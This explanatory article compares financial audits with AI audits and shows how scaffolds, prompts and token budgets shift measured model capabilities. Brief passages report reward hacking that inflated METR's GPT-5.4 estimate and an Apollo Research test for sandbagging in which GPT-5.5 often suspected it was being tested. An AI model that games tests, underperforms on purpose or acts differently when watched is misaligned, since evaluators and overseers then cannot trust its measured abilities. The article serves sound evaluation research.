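# How AI audit findings depend on the auditor's skill and effort

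## Why are two financial audits expected to agree, and how does an AI audit differ?

An AI audit is an independent assessment of whether the evidence supports a claim about an AI system, such as the claim that a model cannot break into a company's network without human help. Much of that evidence comes from evaluations, which are single tests or measurements of the model. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation run evaluations, as do private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, sometimes in a short window before a model's release.

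In finance, two competent firms that audit the same company are expected to reach much the same opinion, and the word "audit" suggests that AI audits should agree too. There is much less reason to expect this of AI audits, because what a test brings out of a model depends on the tester's skill, time and computing power. Financial auditors also exercise judgement, but their rules leave less room for it and a regulator checks their work.

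### The financial audit opinion

Managers prepare a company's financial statements, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that do them. Under *AS 1000*, the PCAOB's standard on auditors' general responsibilities, the auditor must gather enough evidence to judge whether the statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it is big enough to matter to somebody relying on the statements. The auditor has only three options: give an unqualified opinion, depart from one and explain why, or declare that no opinion is possible.

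The auditor's opinion rests on "reasonable assurance", a degree of confidence that the PCAOB describes as high but not absolute. The auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated statements, to an "appropriately low level". The standard sets no percentage for that level. The public tends to read more into the opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies that draws on several older industries, describes an "expectations gap" between the belief that an audit rules out fraud and the auditor's more modest task.

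Financial auditors reach similar opinions mostly because they follow rules on how to form them. British auditors use a national version of the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). Their regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, covers the main ones in its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*. ISA 200 sets the overall objectives. Under ISA 330, an auditor who wants to rely more on one of the company's internal controls must collect more persuasive evidence that the control works. ISA 500 allows auditors to examine every item, specific items picked for a reason, or a sample. Under ISA 530, an auditor who samples must give every item a chance of selection and project any errors onto the whole population.

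The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual*, GAO (2026), sets much tighter rules. For example, to check at 90% confidence that staff approve payments before the money goes out, an auditor draws 45 payments. If all 45 carry an approval, the auditor can rely on the control. One missing approval still allows a rating of moderate risk, and two mean that the control is not working. A payment counts as a failure if its paperwork is missing and the auditor has no other suitable way to check it. An auditor who finds too many failures cannot simply draw more payments to lower the failure rate, and should generally consult a sampling specialist before expanding the sample. The audit file must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand the findings and the main judgements behind them.

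### A sample of 60

Suppose a balance of $10 million, and an auditor who will tolerate a misstatement of up to $500,000 in it, or 5% of the total. The auditor uses monetary unit sampling, a method that gives every single dollar the same chance of selection, so that a $50,000 item is fifty times as likely to come up as a $1,000 item. The remaining input is the reliability factor, a number that stands for the confidence the auditor wants. For 95% confidence and no expected errors, it is 3. The calculation is then:

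sample size = balance × reliability factor ÷ tolerable misstatement
= $10,000,000 × 3 ÷ $500,000 = 60 items

In practice the auditor picks one dollar in every $166,667 and examines the item to which that dollar belongs.

The 3 comes from probability theory and is rounded from 2.996, the negative natural logarithm of 0.05. If 5% of the dollars in the balance were wrong, the chance that 60 dollars picked at random would all be correct would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. An auditor who finds no errors in the sample therefore has good grounds to conclude that the misstatement is smaller than $500,000. The GAO manual gives a similar minimum for compliance tests, 58 items at 95% confidence with a tolerable error rate of 5%.

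Any auditor who uses these inputs will examine 60 items, but auditors may choose different inputs. An auditor who decides that 70% confidence is enough, because the balance looks less risky, uses a factor of about 1.2 and examines 24 items. An auditor who will tolerate only $250,000 of misstatement examines 120. The formula turns these judgements into a number of items and makes them explicit, so a reviewer can find and dispute them.

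*AS 2315*, the PCAOB's US standard on audit sampling, separates sampling risk from nonsampling risk, a distinction that matters for the comparison with AI. Sampling risk is the chance that the 60 items happen to be unlike the rest, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong, such as choosing a procedure that could never have revealed the problem or failing to recognise a misstatement when looking at it. Because of nonsampling risk, an auditor can examine every item in the balance and still miss the error. No formula reduces this risk, but the PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can make it negligible.

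### How far financial auditors agree in practice

In a small experiment, the FRC entered the same scenario into the sample size calculators of the seven largest audit firms in its inspection programme. The scenario had a population worth £31.5 million, a materiality threshold of £1.2 million, significant risk, and no assurance from other audit work. The calculators gave samples of between 71 and 79 items, and the formula above, with a factor of 3, gives 79. This is close agreement for tools that the firms built separately, although most firms started from the same American guide to audit sampling.

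But the regulator had fixed in advance the judgements on which auditors differ. For a balance they rate as low risk, the firms require between 33% and 50% confidence. They give data analytics (computer analysis of the company's figures) between 20% and 60% credit, and more credit means a smaller sample. When the FRC looked at real audits, it found that several teams had overestimated the assurance from their other work and so examined too few items to support a conclusion. The teams seldom recorded the reasons for their judgements. Overall, the FRC described "substantial variation" between the firms' final methods, although these were built on similar statistical models.

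Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) reported similar evidence from an American survey in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*. They asked the national offices of six large firms what confidence level and tolerable failure rate they used to calculate sample sizes for tests of controls. Typical answers were 90% to 95% confidence and a tolerable failure rate of 5% to 10%, which together imply samples of 22 to 59 items for the same kind of test. They add that a firm with a small sample may be doing more work elsewhere in the audit, so different sample sizes need not mean different overall assurance.

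Both studies compare firms' policies and tools. Neither gave two teams the same client's file to see whether their opinions matched, so they provide more evidence about differences in effort than in opinions.

Inspection comes a little closer to a second opinion. PCAOB inspectors reopen a finished audit and ask whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. If not, the audit goes into Part I.A of the firm's public inspection report. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these shares of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the six largest US firms:

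| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across firms of all sizes, the rate was 46% in the 2023 inspections (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*) and 39% in 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams*, 2025). The rate was higher still for audits of brokerage firms, where inspectors found fault with 66% of those they examined in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

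Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so these deficiency rates do not describe the average audit. A deficiency also does not usually mean that the opinion was wrong. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that an audit can be deficient without the company's statements being materially misstated. Inspectors assess whether the auditor did enough work to justify the opinion, which is also a concern in AI audits.

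A commentator on CLS Blue Sky Blog doubts the sudden fall to 8% (*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, 2026). The commentator calculates that recent trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and that so large a one-year improvement had a 1 in 14,000 probability of happening by chance if inspectors picked comparable audits in both years. EY credits its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The commentator suspects a more lenient regulator, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, but concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process. The dispute shows that a deficiency rate also depends on how hard the inspectors look.

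Uniform procedure can also become box-checking. Brundage and colleagues point out that PCAOB inspections have repeatedly raised concerns that this risks missing systemic problems. Two auditors who follow the same checklist may agree and both be wrong. Financial auditors also differ, sometimes by a factor of two or three in sample size, but their differences come from identifiable inputs, and an inspector can reopen the file to examine them.

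### An AI audit, step by step

AI auditors have no comparable body of rules. Brundage and colleagues found that they almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case with the developer. Their work still follows a recognisable order, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers most of it. OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders run these tests because its own models undergo them.

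The auditor first chooses a claim to test. OpenAI distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how two models compare. The choice affects how the auditor sets up the tests. To compare two models fairly, the auditor fixes the tasks, scoring and budget in advance and gives both models the same or similarly standard tools. This set-up can understate what either model is capable of, because finding the most a model can do requires fitting the tools to that model. An example of a capability claim is that a certain model cannot break into a small company's server by itself.

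The auditor now needs to build or borrow tasks, in this case perhaps 20 practice servers, each with a known weakness. Borrowed tasks save time, but if they are public, the model may have been trained on the answers, which inflates the score. Home-made tasks may be faulty. A missing file or an unfair scoring rule can make a task impossible, so the model looks weaker than it is. A financial auditor checks that the list of items is complete before sampling from it, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to break into a server. The 20 tasks therefore reflect the AI auditor's own idea of the subject, and the auditor cannot project the result onto everything left out. Even with a complete list, there would be statistical limits on what 20 failures could prove.

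Next the auditor has to draw out what the model can do, using prompts, tools, scaffolds, computing budget or further training. This step, called elicitation, depends most on the auditor's skill and effort. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop; OpenAI and some others call it a harness. The token budget is the number of tokens (word pieces) the model may process on a task before the test stops.

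Suppose Auditor A describes each server to the model in writing and asks for a complete attack in a single reply. The model gets into 2 of the 20 servers. Auditor B, who has more time, puts the same model in a scaffold where it can run commands, read the error messages, keep notes and try again, and gives it a token budget 50 times as large. The model now gets into 9. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the performance better elicitation would have shown. For Auditor A's test, it is at least 7 servers, or 35 percentage points.

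Auditor A made no arithmetic mistake and reported nothing false. But the score of 2 is only a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much and may be able to do more. B's score of 9 is also a lower bound, since an Auditor C might reach 14. A cannot tell from its own test how much more the model can do, so A's score would not support a claim that the model is nearly harmless. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation of this kind a measurement failure.

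The elicitation gap is what financial auditors call nonsampling risk. If Auditor A built 200 servers instead of 20, it would have a more precise estimate of how well the model does with one reply and no tools, but the gap would not change. The PCAOB can treat nonsampling risk as nearly negligible because financial auditors have settled procedures that can be supervised. AI auditors are still working out the right procedure, and each new model may respond best to a different one.

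The next step is scoring, which leaves room for judgement. Models sometimes score points on a task by exploiting a shortcut in the test instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI describes a case from METR, which measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they would take a person. METR first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. After human reviewers went through the runs and stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An auditor who skipped this review would have reported more than twice that figure for the same model and the same runs.

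The auditor must then interpret the score. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused the task, or that it deliberately held back because it recognised a test. Apollo Research looked for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5.5 by indicating to the model that high scores might lead its developers to block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the comparison samples. Auditors could reasonably disagree about whether this result is reassuring or worrying.

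It is also unclear what score in an AI audit should cause concern. A financial auditor compares the projected misstatement with a tolerable amount set when planning the sample. Organisations differ substantially, as Brundage and colleagues observe, on whether 9 servers out of 20 makes a model dangerous, and many do not write down their criteria for passing or failing.

Finally, OpenAI wants the audit report to include the claim, the exact system under test, the scaffold, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. Such a report would show readers that Auditor A allowed one reply and no tools. Current practice falls well short of this. Brundage and colleagues found that public reports often leave out critical details of method and that many evaluations rely on prompts or expertise that nobody has fully documented. An outsider who could follow a financial audit file would therefore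 often be unable to follow an AI audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

The auditor's choices affect all of these steps, most of all red-teaming, where people attack a model as an adversary would to make it misbehave. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that red-teaming methods are "skill-dependent and frequently fail to be rigorous in practice". They also think that lack of time and resources may be the greatest obstacle to rigorous work. Certification in aviation or nuclear safety takes months, while assessors of an AI model rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. Outside assessors also generally have only a fraction of the developer's staff and computing power.

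## How much do prompts and scaffolds change a measured capability?

Auditor B's model broke into more servers than Auditor A's partly because B used a better scaffold. With the budget held fixed, changing the scaffold or prompt can shift a score by as little as an unmeasurable amount or as much as almost 30 percentage points. The kind of task explains much of that range, and the model explains some of the rest.

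### How a scaffold acts on a score

The scaffold runs each command the model writes and adds the output to the conversation until the model submits an answer or the token budget runs out.

Tools determine what the model can attempt. For example, a model without a browser cannot look anything up. Some scaffolds also make the model write a plan before it acts, or use a second copy of the model to check the work. Others let it retry a failed action.

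Errors compound over a long task, so retries help more there than on a short one. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time. It will complete the whole task about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). If the scaffold lets the model notice and repair half of its errors, each step succeeds 98.5% of the time and the whole task about 74%. On a one-step task, the same scaffold would add only 1.5 percentage points.

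Long tasks can also fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A scaffold that deletes the oldest messages when the window is full may delete a password that the model found early and needs later. Compaction avoids this by condensing the earlier material and keeping what is relevant to the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps, when the scaffold used compaction.

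### Prompts on short questions

Prompts and scaffolds have much less room to affect a score when the model simply answers questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collates benchmarks, compared four popular software packages for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. The packages word the instructions differently and use different default temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's output is). When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

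The score differences between prompts were not statistically significant. A score of about 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of roughly 3 points, and Epoch AI saw variation of this size even when it repeated the test with identical settings. Epoch AI also reports that prompts mattered more for older models.

On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the scaffold the most important choice when setting up such a benchmark.

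The choice of programming interface or hosting company can also change a score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one that most testers use. Epoch AI found that some outside hosting companies cut off a model's answers or returned empty ones. A tester who does not check for this will record the hosting service's failures as the model's.

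### A controlled comparison on GAIA

Most evidence on scaffolds comes from comparisons that changed several things at once. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tried to isolate the scaffold's effect and registered his predictions before collecting the data. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 tasks from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2.

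The study compared three scaffolds. ReAct, a standard design, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The planner-actor-rater scaffold has one role plan, another use the tools, and a third judge whether the answer needs more work. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model first writes a full plan without any tools, then carries it out in a fresh conversation. Five models attempted every task three times with each scaffold, for a total of 6,255 planned runs.

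The table gives the share of correct answers at Level 2. It excludes runs ended by a software fault, except in the last column, which counts them as wrong answers.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Gap between best and worst | Gap with faulty runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points | 14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points | 10 points |
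| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% | 26 points | 20 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points | 6 points |

An auditor who tested Opus only with ReAct would have reported that it solves a little over half of these tasks, when it can solve more than four-fifths.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold because they need less help. This held among Anthropic's models at Level 1, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The prediction failed at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of all. Starace offers two explanations and says he cannot tell from his data which is right. A poor scaffold may hurt strong models more when the task is hard, or Opus's scores may have had little room to vary at Level 1, where they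 were above 80% with every scaffold.

The more structured scaffolds improved results without making the model do more. At Level 2, ReAct runs averaged 22 tool calls, against about 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-executor. But when a tool call failed, ReAct runs reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-executor. This is consistent with scaffolds helping by limiting the damage from errors, although Starace did not test the mechanism.

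A more structured scaffold did not always improve results either. Haiku did worse with the planner-executor scaffold than with plain ReAct. Starace also expected planning ahead to help with tasks that involve reading documents. It did not, though he had only 16 such tasks.

### How far to trust the 28 points

Two of the study's several flaws bear directly on its headline figure. The first is that, partway through, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that the company's own published software could not read. This spoiled 314 runs, all with Anthropic models and none with ReAct. Opus lost 96 of its 516 Level 2 runs on the other two scaffolds.

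Counting those runs as wrong answers, which gives the gap of 14 points, is too harsh, because the model might have gone on to solve some of the tasks. Leaving them out gives a gap of 28 points, but assumes that they would have succeeded about as often as the rest. That may be too generous, because the fault arose where earlier web addresses had already dropped out of the context, which probably happened more in long runs on harder tasks. The real gap for Opus is most likely between 14 and 28 points.

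The second flaw is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, whereas the planner-actor-rater and planner-executor scaffolds had the same search tool and text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Between the other two scaffolds, Opus's scores at Level 2 differed by only 1 to 4 points, depending on how one counts the faulty runs, while Haiku's differed by 20 to 26.

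This comparison looks much closer to the prediction that failed, since the strong model's score barely changed and the weak model's changed a great deal. It still supports the prediction only partly, because Gemini, which is stronger than Sonnet on these tasks, differed by 11 points and Sonnet by only 2 to 4. But Opus is the most sensitive model only if the scaffold with the unusual set of tools is included. The distinction between the tools and the rest of the scaffold matters less to an auditor, because choosing tools is also part of elicitation and a poor choice also lowers the score.

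Starace had also planned to turn on the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, but left it off to control costs. A scaffold that forces the model to write a plan may partly replace what reasoning mode does, so the gaps could be smaller with reasoning mode on. Also, 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, all of them for Anthropic models. The study is good evidence that the scaffold can move a score by more than 10 points, but weaker evidence about which models are most sensitive to it.

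### Scaffolds tuned to a benchmark

Starace used generic scaffolds and did not adapt them to each model. Developers competing for a high place on a public leaderboard put in far more effort. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a deliberately simple scaffold with two programming tools and a file editor. The model solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

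This 29-point gap is about as large as Starace's, but it compares a modest effort with the best of many competing ones. The leading scaffolds often use more computing power, and many include instructions written for this benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating a bug and for writing a test. The gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold's design, but it does show how far a quick test can fall below what determined people get out of the same model.

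Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 at both levels of effort. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected 54% with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected 55% and 66%. They think the gap on Cybench was smaller because far fewer people had tried to raise scores there. If so, a small known gap may only mean that nobody has yet worked hard on elicitation, which is a problem for anyone using past gaps as a safety margin.

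The developer's training can matter more than the scaffold. In 2023, OpenAI's training of GPT-4 after pretraining raised its success on one set of agent tasks by 26 points. Outside testers then improved the prompts and tools and had the model choose among several possible actions, which added only 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. They tested much weaker models than today's, so the small gain is a poor guide to current ones.

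### Where the scaffold made little difference

The best evidence against large scaffold effects comes from safety tests. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 answers from six models on benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds.

ReAct lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, and so did a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. Both drops were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model, and combines the replies. It lowered the score by 7.3 points.

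Much of that drop seems to come from the question format. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and when map-reduce split them up, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras repeated part of the test with the options restored, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none for a fifth, Llama 4.

In a separate experiment he asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and scores on the safety benchmarks differed by about 5 to 20 points. He also scored the two forms differently, so part of this difference may come from the scoring. When the form stayed the same, a scaffold that showed every copy of the model the full question made almost no difference. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without it.

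Gringras found small average effects but large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. He therefore recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold separately.

His results are compatible with Starace's because the tasks were so different. A model can answer a question about bias in a single reply. The ReAct scaffold in this study gave the model a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's own text. It called the model again only if the model used one of these tools, which happened in about a quarter of the runs. In the rest, "ReAct" was little more than a single question with a longer prompt. Starace's scaffold of the same name made 22 tool calls per Level 2 task, so a scaffold's name is a poor guide to what it contributed.

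Large effects therefore tend to appear when a task takes many steps and the scaffold supplies something the model needs, such as a suitable tool or a record of earlier work. They can also appear on short questions if the scaffold removes something essential, such as the answer options that map-reduce dropped. Effects are small when the model can answer immediately or already scores too high to improve much.

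These conditions do not explain every result. GPT-5.5 still failed about a fifth of the Level 2 tasks on GAIA, yet its score hardly depended on the scaffold. Epoch AI thinks weaker models are generally more sensitive, but Starace's data only partly support this. An auditor cannot yet predict how much the scaffold will affect a new model's score, and has to try more than one to find out.

### Do models at least keep their order?

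If scaffolds moved every model's score by a similar amount, auditors could still agree on which model is the most capable. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) is sometimes cited for this. It uses results from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds to test whether a few tasks could replace a whole benchmark, which would be cheaper.

His predicted scores were less accurate for scaffolds that were not in his data. They explained 65% of the variation (R² = 0.65), compared with 90% when the data included the same scaffolds. The predicted order was much less affected. Across all his tests, the best methods had a rank correlation with the true order of between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Even in the worst case, about 90% of pairs were in the right order.

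Ndzomga tested whether a subset of tasks ranks agents, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, in the same order as the full set. He did not test whether models keep their order when they all switch to a different scaffold, and he had only two scaffolds on seven of the eight benchmarks.

Starace's results suggest that the ranking of models can change with the scaffold. At Level 2, with the faulty runs left out, the top model was GPT-5.5 with ReAct, Opus with planner-actor-rater and Gemini with planner-executor. The margins are small enough that chance could account for some of these changes. If the faulty runs count as wrong answers, GPT-5.5 is also the top model with planner-actor-rater.

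*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar change in ranking among three models on tasks with a simulated user. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last under another, and changing only the scaffold moved a model's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 15 tasks for each combination, none of these differences was statistically significant. Together, the two studies give reason to doubt that rankings stay the same across scaffolds, but they do not show how often a ranking changes.

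### What published results leave out

Readers can adjust for a weak scaffold only if the report describes it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to check what academic papers disclose when they test AI models. It found 18,574 such papers published since 2022 and could read 4,766 in full. Among the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had tools. Among those on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, reported every setting that applied to their model.

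Gringras and Salahshoor also found that the typical paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on Epoch AI's index of general capability. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is only about 8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on that index. The 10.45-point gap reflects the choice of an older or cheaper model, not the effect of a scaffold, although both can make AI look less capable than it is.

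Small losses from several settings can also compound. If nine independent choices each reduce a model's performance by 5%, the model keeps 63% of its original performance (0.95⁹). At 10% each, it keeps 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified, where nine successive downgrades lower a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Their example overstates the effect of settings alone, because only three of the nine steps were measured directly on the benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model. The other six are estimates, and in practice a good choice in one setting can partly offset a bad one in another.

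Disclosure is improving slowly. The share of papers that report every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in the first months of 2026. These are academic papers, not audits, and an auditor may record more in a confidential report than in a public one.

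## How much does the testing budget change the result?

Even in a good scaffold, a model fails a task if the test stops before the model finishes. Besides setting a token budget, testers may cap the turns a model takes (a turn is one action and the response to it) or the attempts it makes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a larger cap can multiply the length of the tasks a model can handle for some kinds of task. For others, a cap hundreds of times larger changes almost nothing.

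### Why more tokens help

A model can use extra tokens for a longer attempt, which leaves more room to correct mistakes, or for additional attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Extra attempts help only if there is a way to tell which one worked. A model that writes software can run it to check whether it works. In a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the model must find a hidden piece of text, finding the text proves success. A model that answers a medical question gets no such signal, and may replace a good answer with a worse one.

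*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feedback with six models, five benchmarks and a single ReAct scaffold. The models could submit answers repeatedly within a run. In half the runs they were told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, resubmitting raised scores by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without. Feedback made no significant difference on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where models can check their ideas by running code. It helped a little on SWE-Bench Pro, where models can also run code, so the ability to check their own work does not fully explain when feedback helps.

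A larger budget does not help a model that stops early. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes agents that finish with part of their budget unused, or submit a flawed revision when a correct proof is already in memory. In the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues stopped a model once it had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. This rule ended more than 90% of those runs on four of the five benchmarks. On TerminalBench, about a third ran out of tokens instead.

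### What AISI measured

For *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges that simulate a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain. Performance also depended on the model, as GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network at 10 million tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

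No model in that study finished the company network, which AISI calls The Last Ones. Later models did, but only with a budget of at least 30 million tokens. In AISI's tests of May 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues studied five models on the same network and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, at a low one. The earlier study's finding of no plateau therefore does not hold for every model.

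AISI also has a suite of narrow cyber tasks, each much shorter than a range. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI ran some of these with a cap of 50 million tokens, and the security company Irregular ran its own tasks with a cap of 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget passed 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI cautions that it had enough runs to show the trend but too few to estimate the true success rates precisely.

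Outside cybersecurity the results are mixed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues, whose data this post draws on, also measured the gain from a different starting point, the top of the range that published tests normally use:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
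|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Software | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on software are consistent with the 25% figure because most of the improvement comes before the usual upper limit. An auditor who stopped at 1 million tokens would miss that improvement. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 tasks and the gain varied widely between models.

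As runs got longer, all six models' HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual budget. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.78. They picked the best attempt using the scoring guide, which a patient or doctor would not have.

### Newer models gain more

AISI and Irregular found that older models' performance levelled off sooner as the budget increased. Before about November 2025, a bigger budget mostly led to failed attempts that used more tokens, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from errors. Newer models can keep making progress for longer. McFadyen and colleagues attribute the improvement between generations mainly to newer models solving harder tasks, and doing so more reliably. The number of tokens used per task fell less consistently.

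AISI measures the effect using an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models on narrow cyber tasks, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

The cap also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. Among models released in the year before the July post, the horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at the higher cap. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. At the midpoints of those ranges, the horizon would grow 16-fold in 180 days at the higher cap and about fivefold at the lower one. Two auditors who track the same models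 at different caps would therefore disagree more with each new release.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though at large budgets each tenfold increase helped less than the one before. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of AISI's tasks, depending on the suite.

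### Human time and tokens

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. Plotted against the time a skilled person needs, these minimums roughly follow a power law:

tokens = k × (human time)ᵃ

Here k is a constant, and the exponent a sets how quickly the number of tokens needed grows with the time a task takes a person. AISI reports that a is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five times as many tokens if a is 0.7, and ten times as many if a is 1.

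AISI's rule of thumb is steeper than its power law. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week-long task at billions, so going from a minute to an hour multiplies the time by 60 and the tokens by about 1,000. AISI does not state whether the exponent applies to human time or to tokens. If it fitted human time as a power of tokens, an exponent of 0.7 would mean that a task 60 times as long needs about 350 times the tokens, which is closer to the rule of thumb. Until AISI publishes the full analysis, an auditor cannot safely use the law to calculate a cap.

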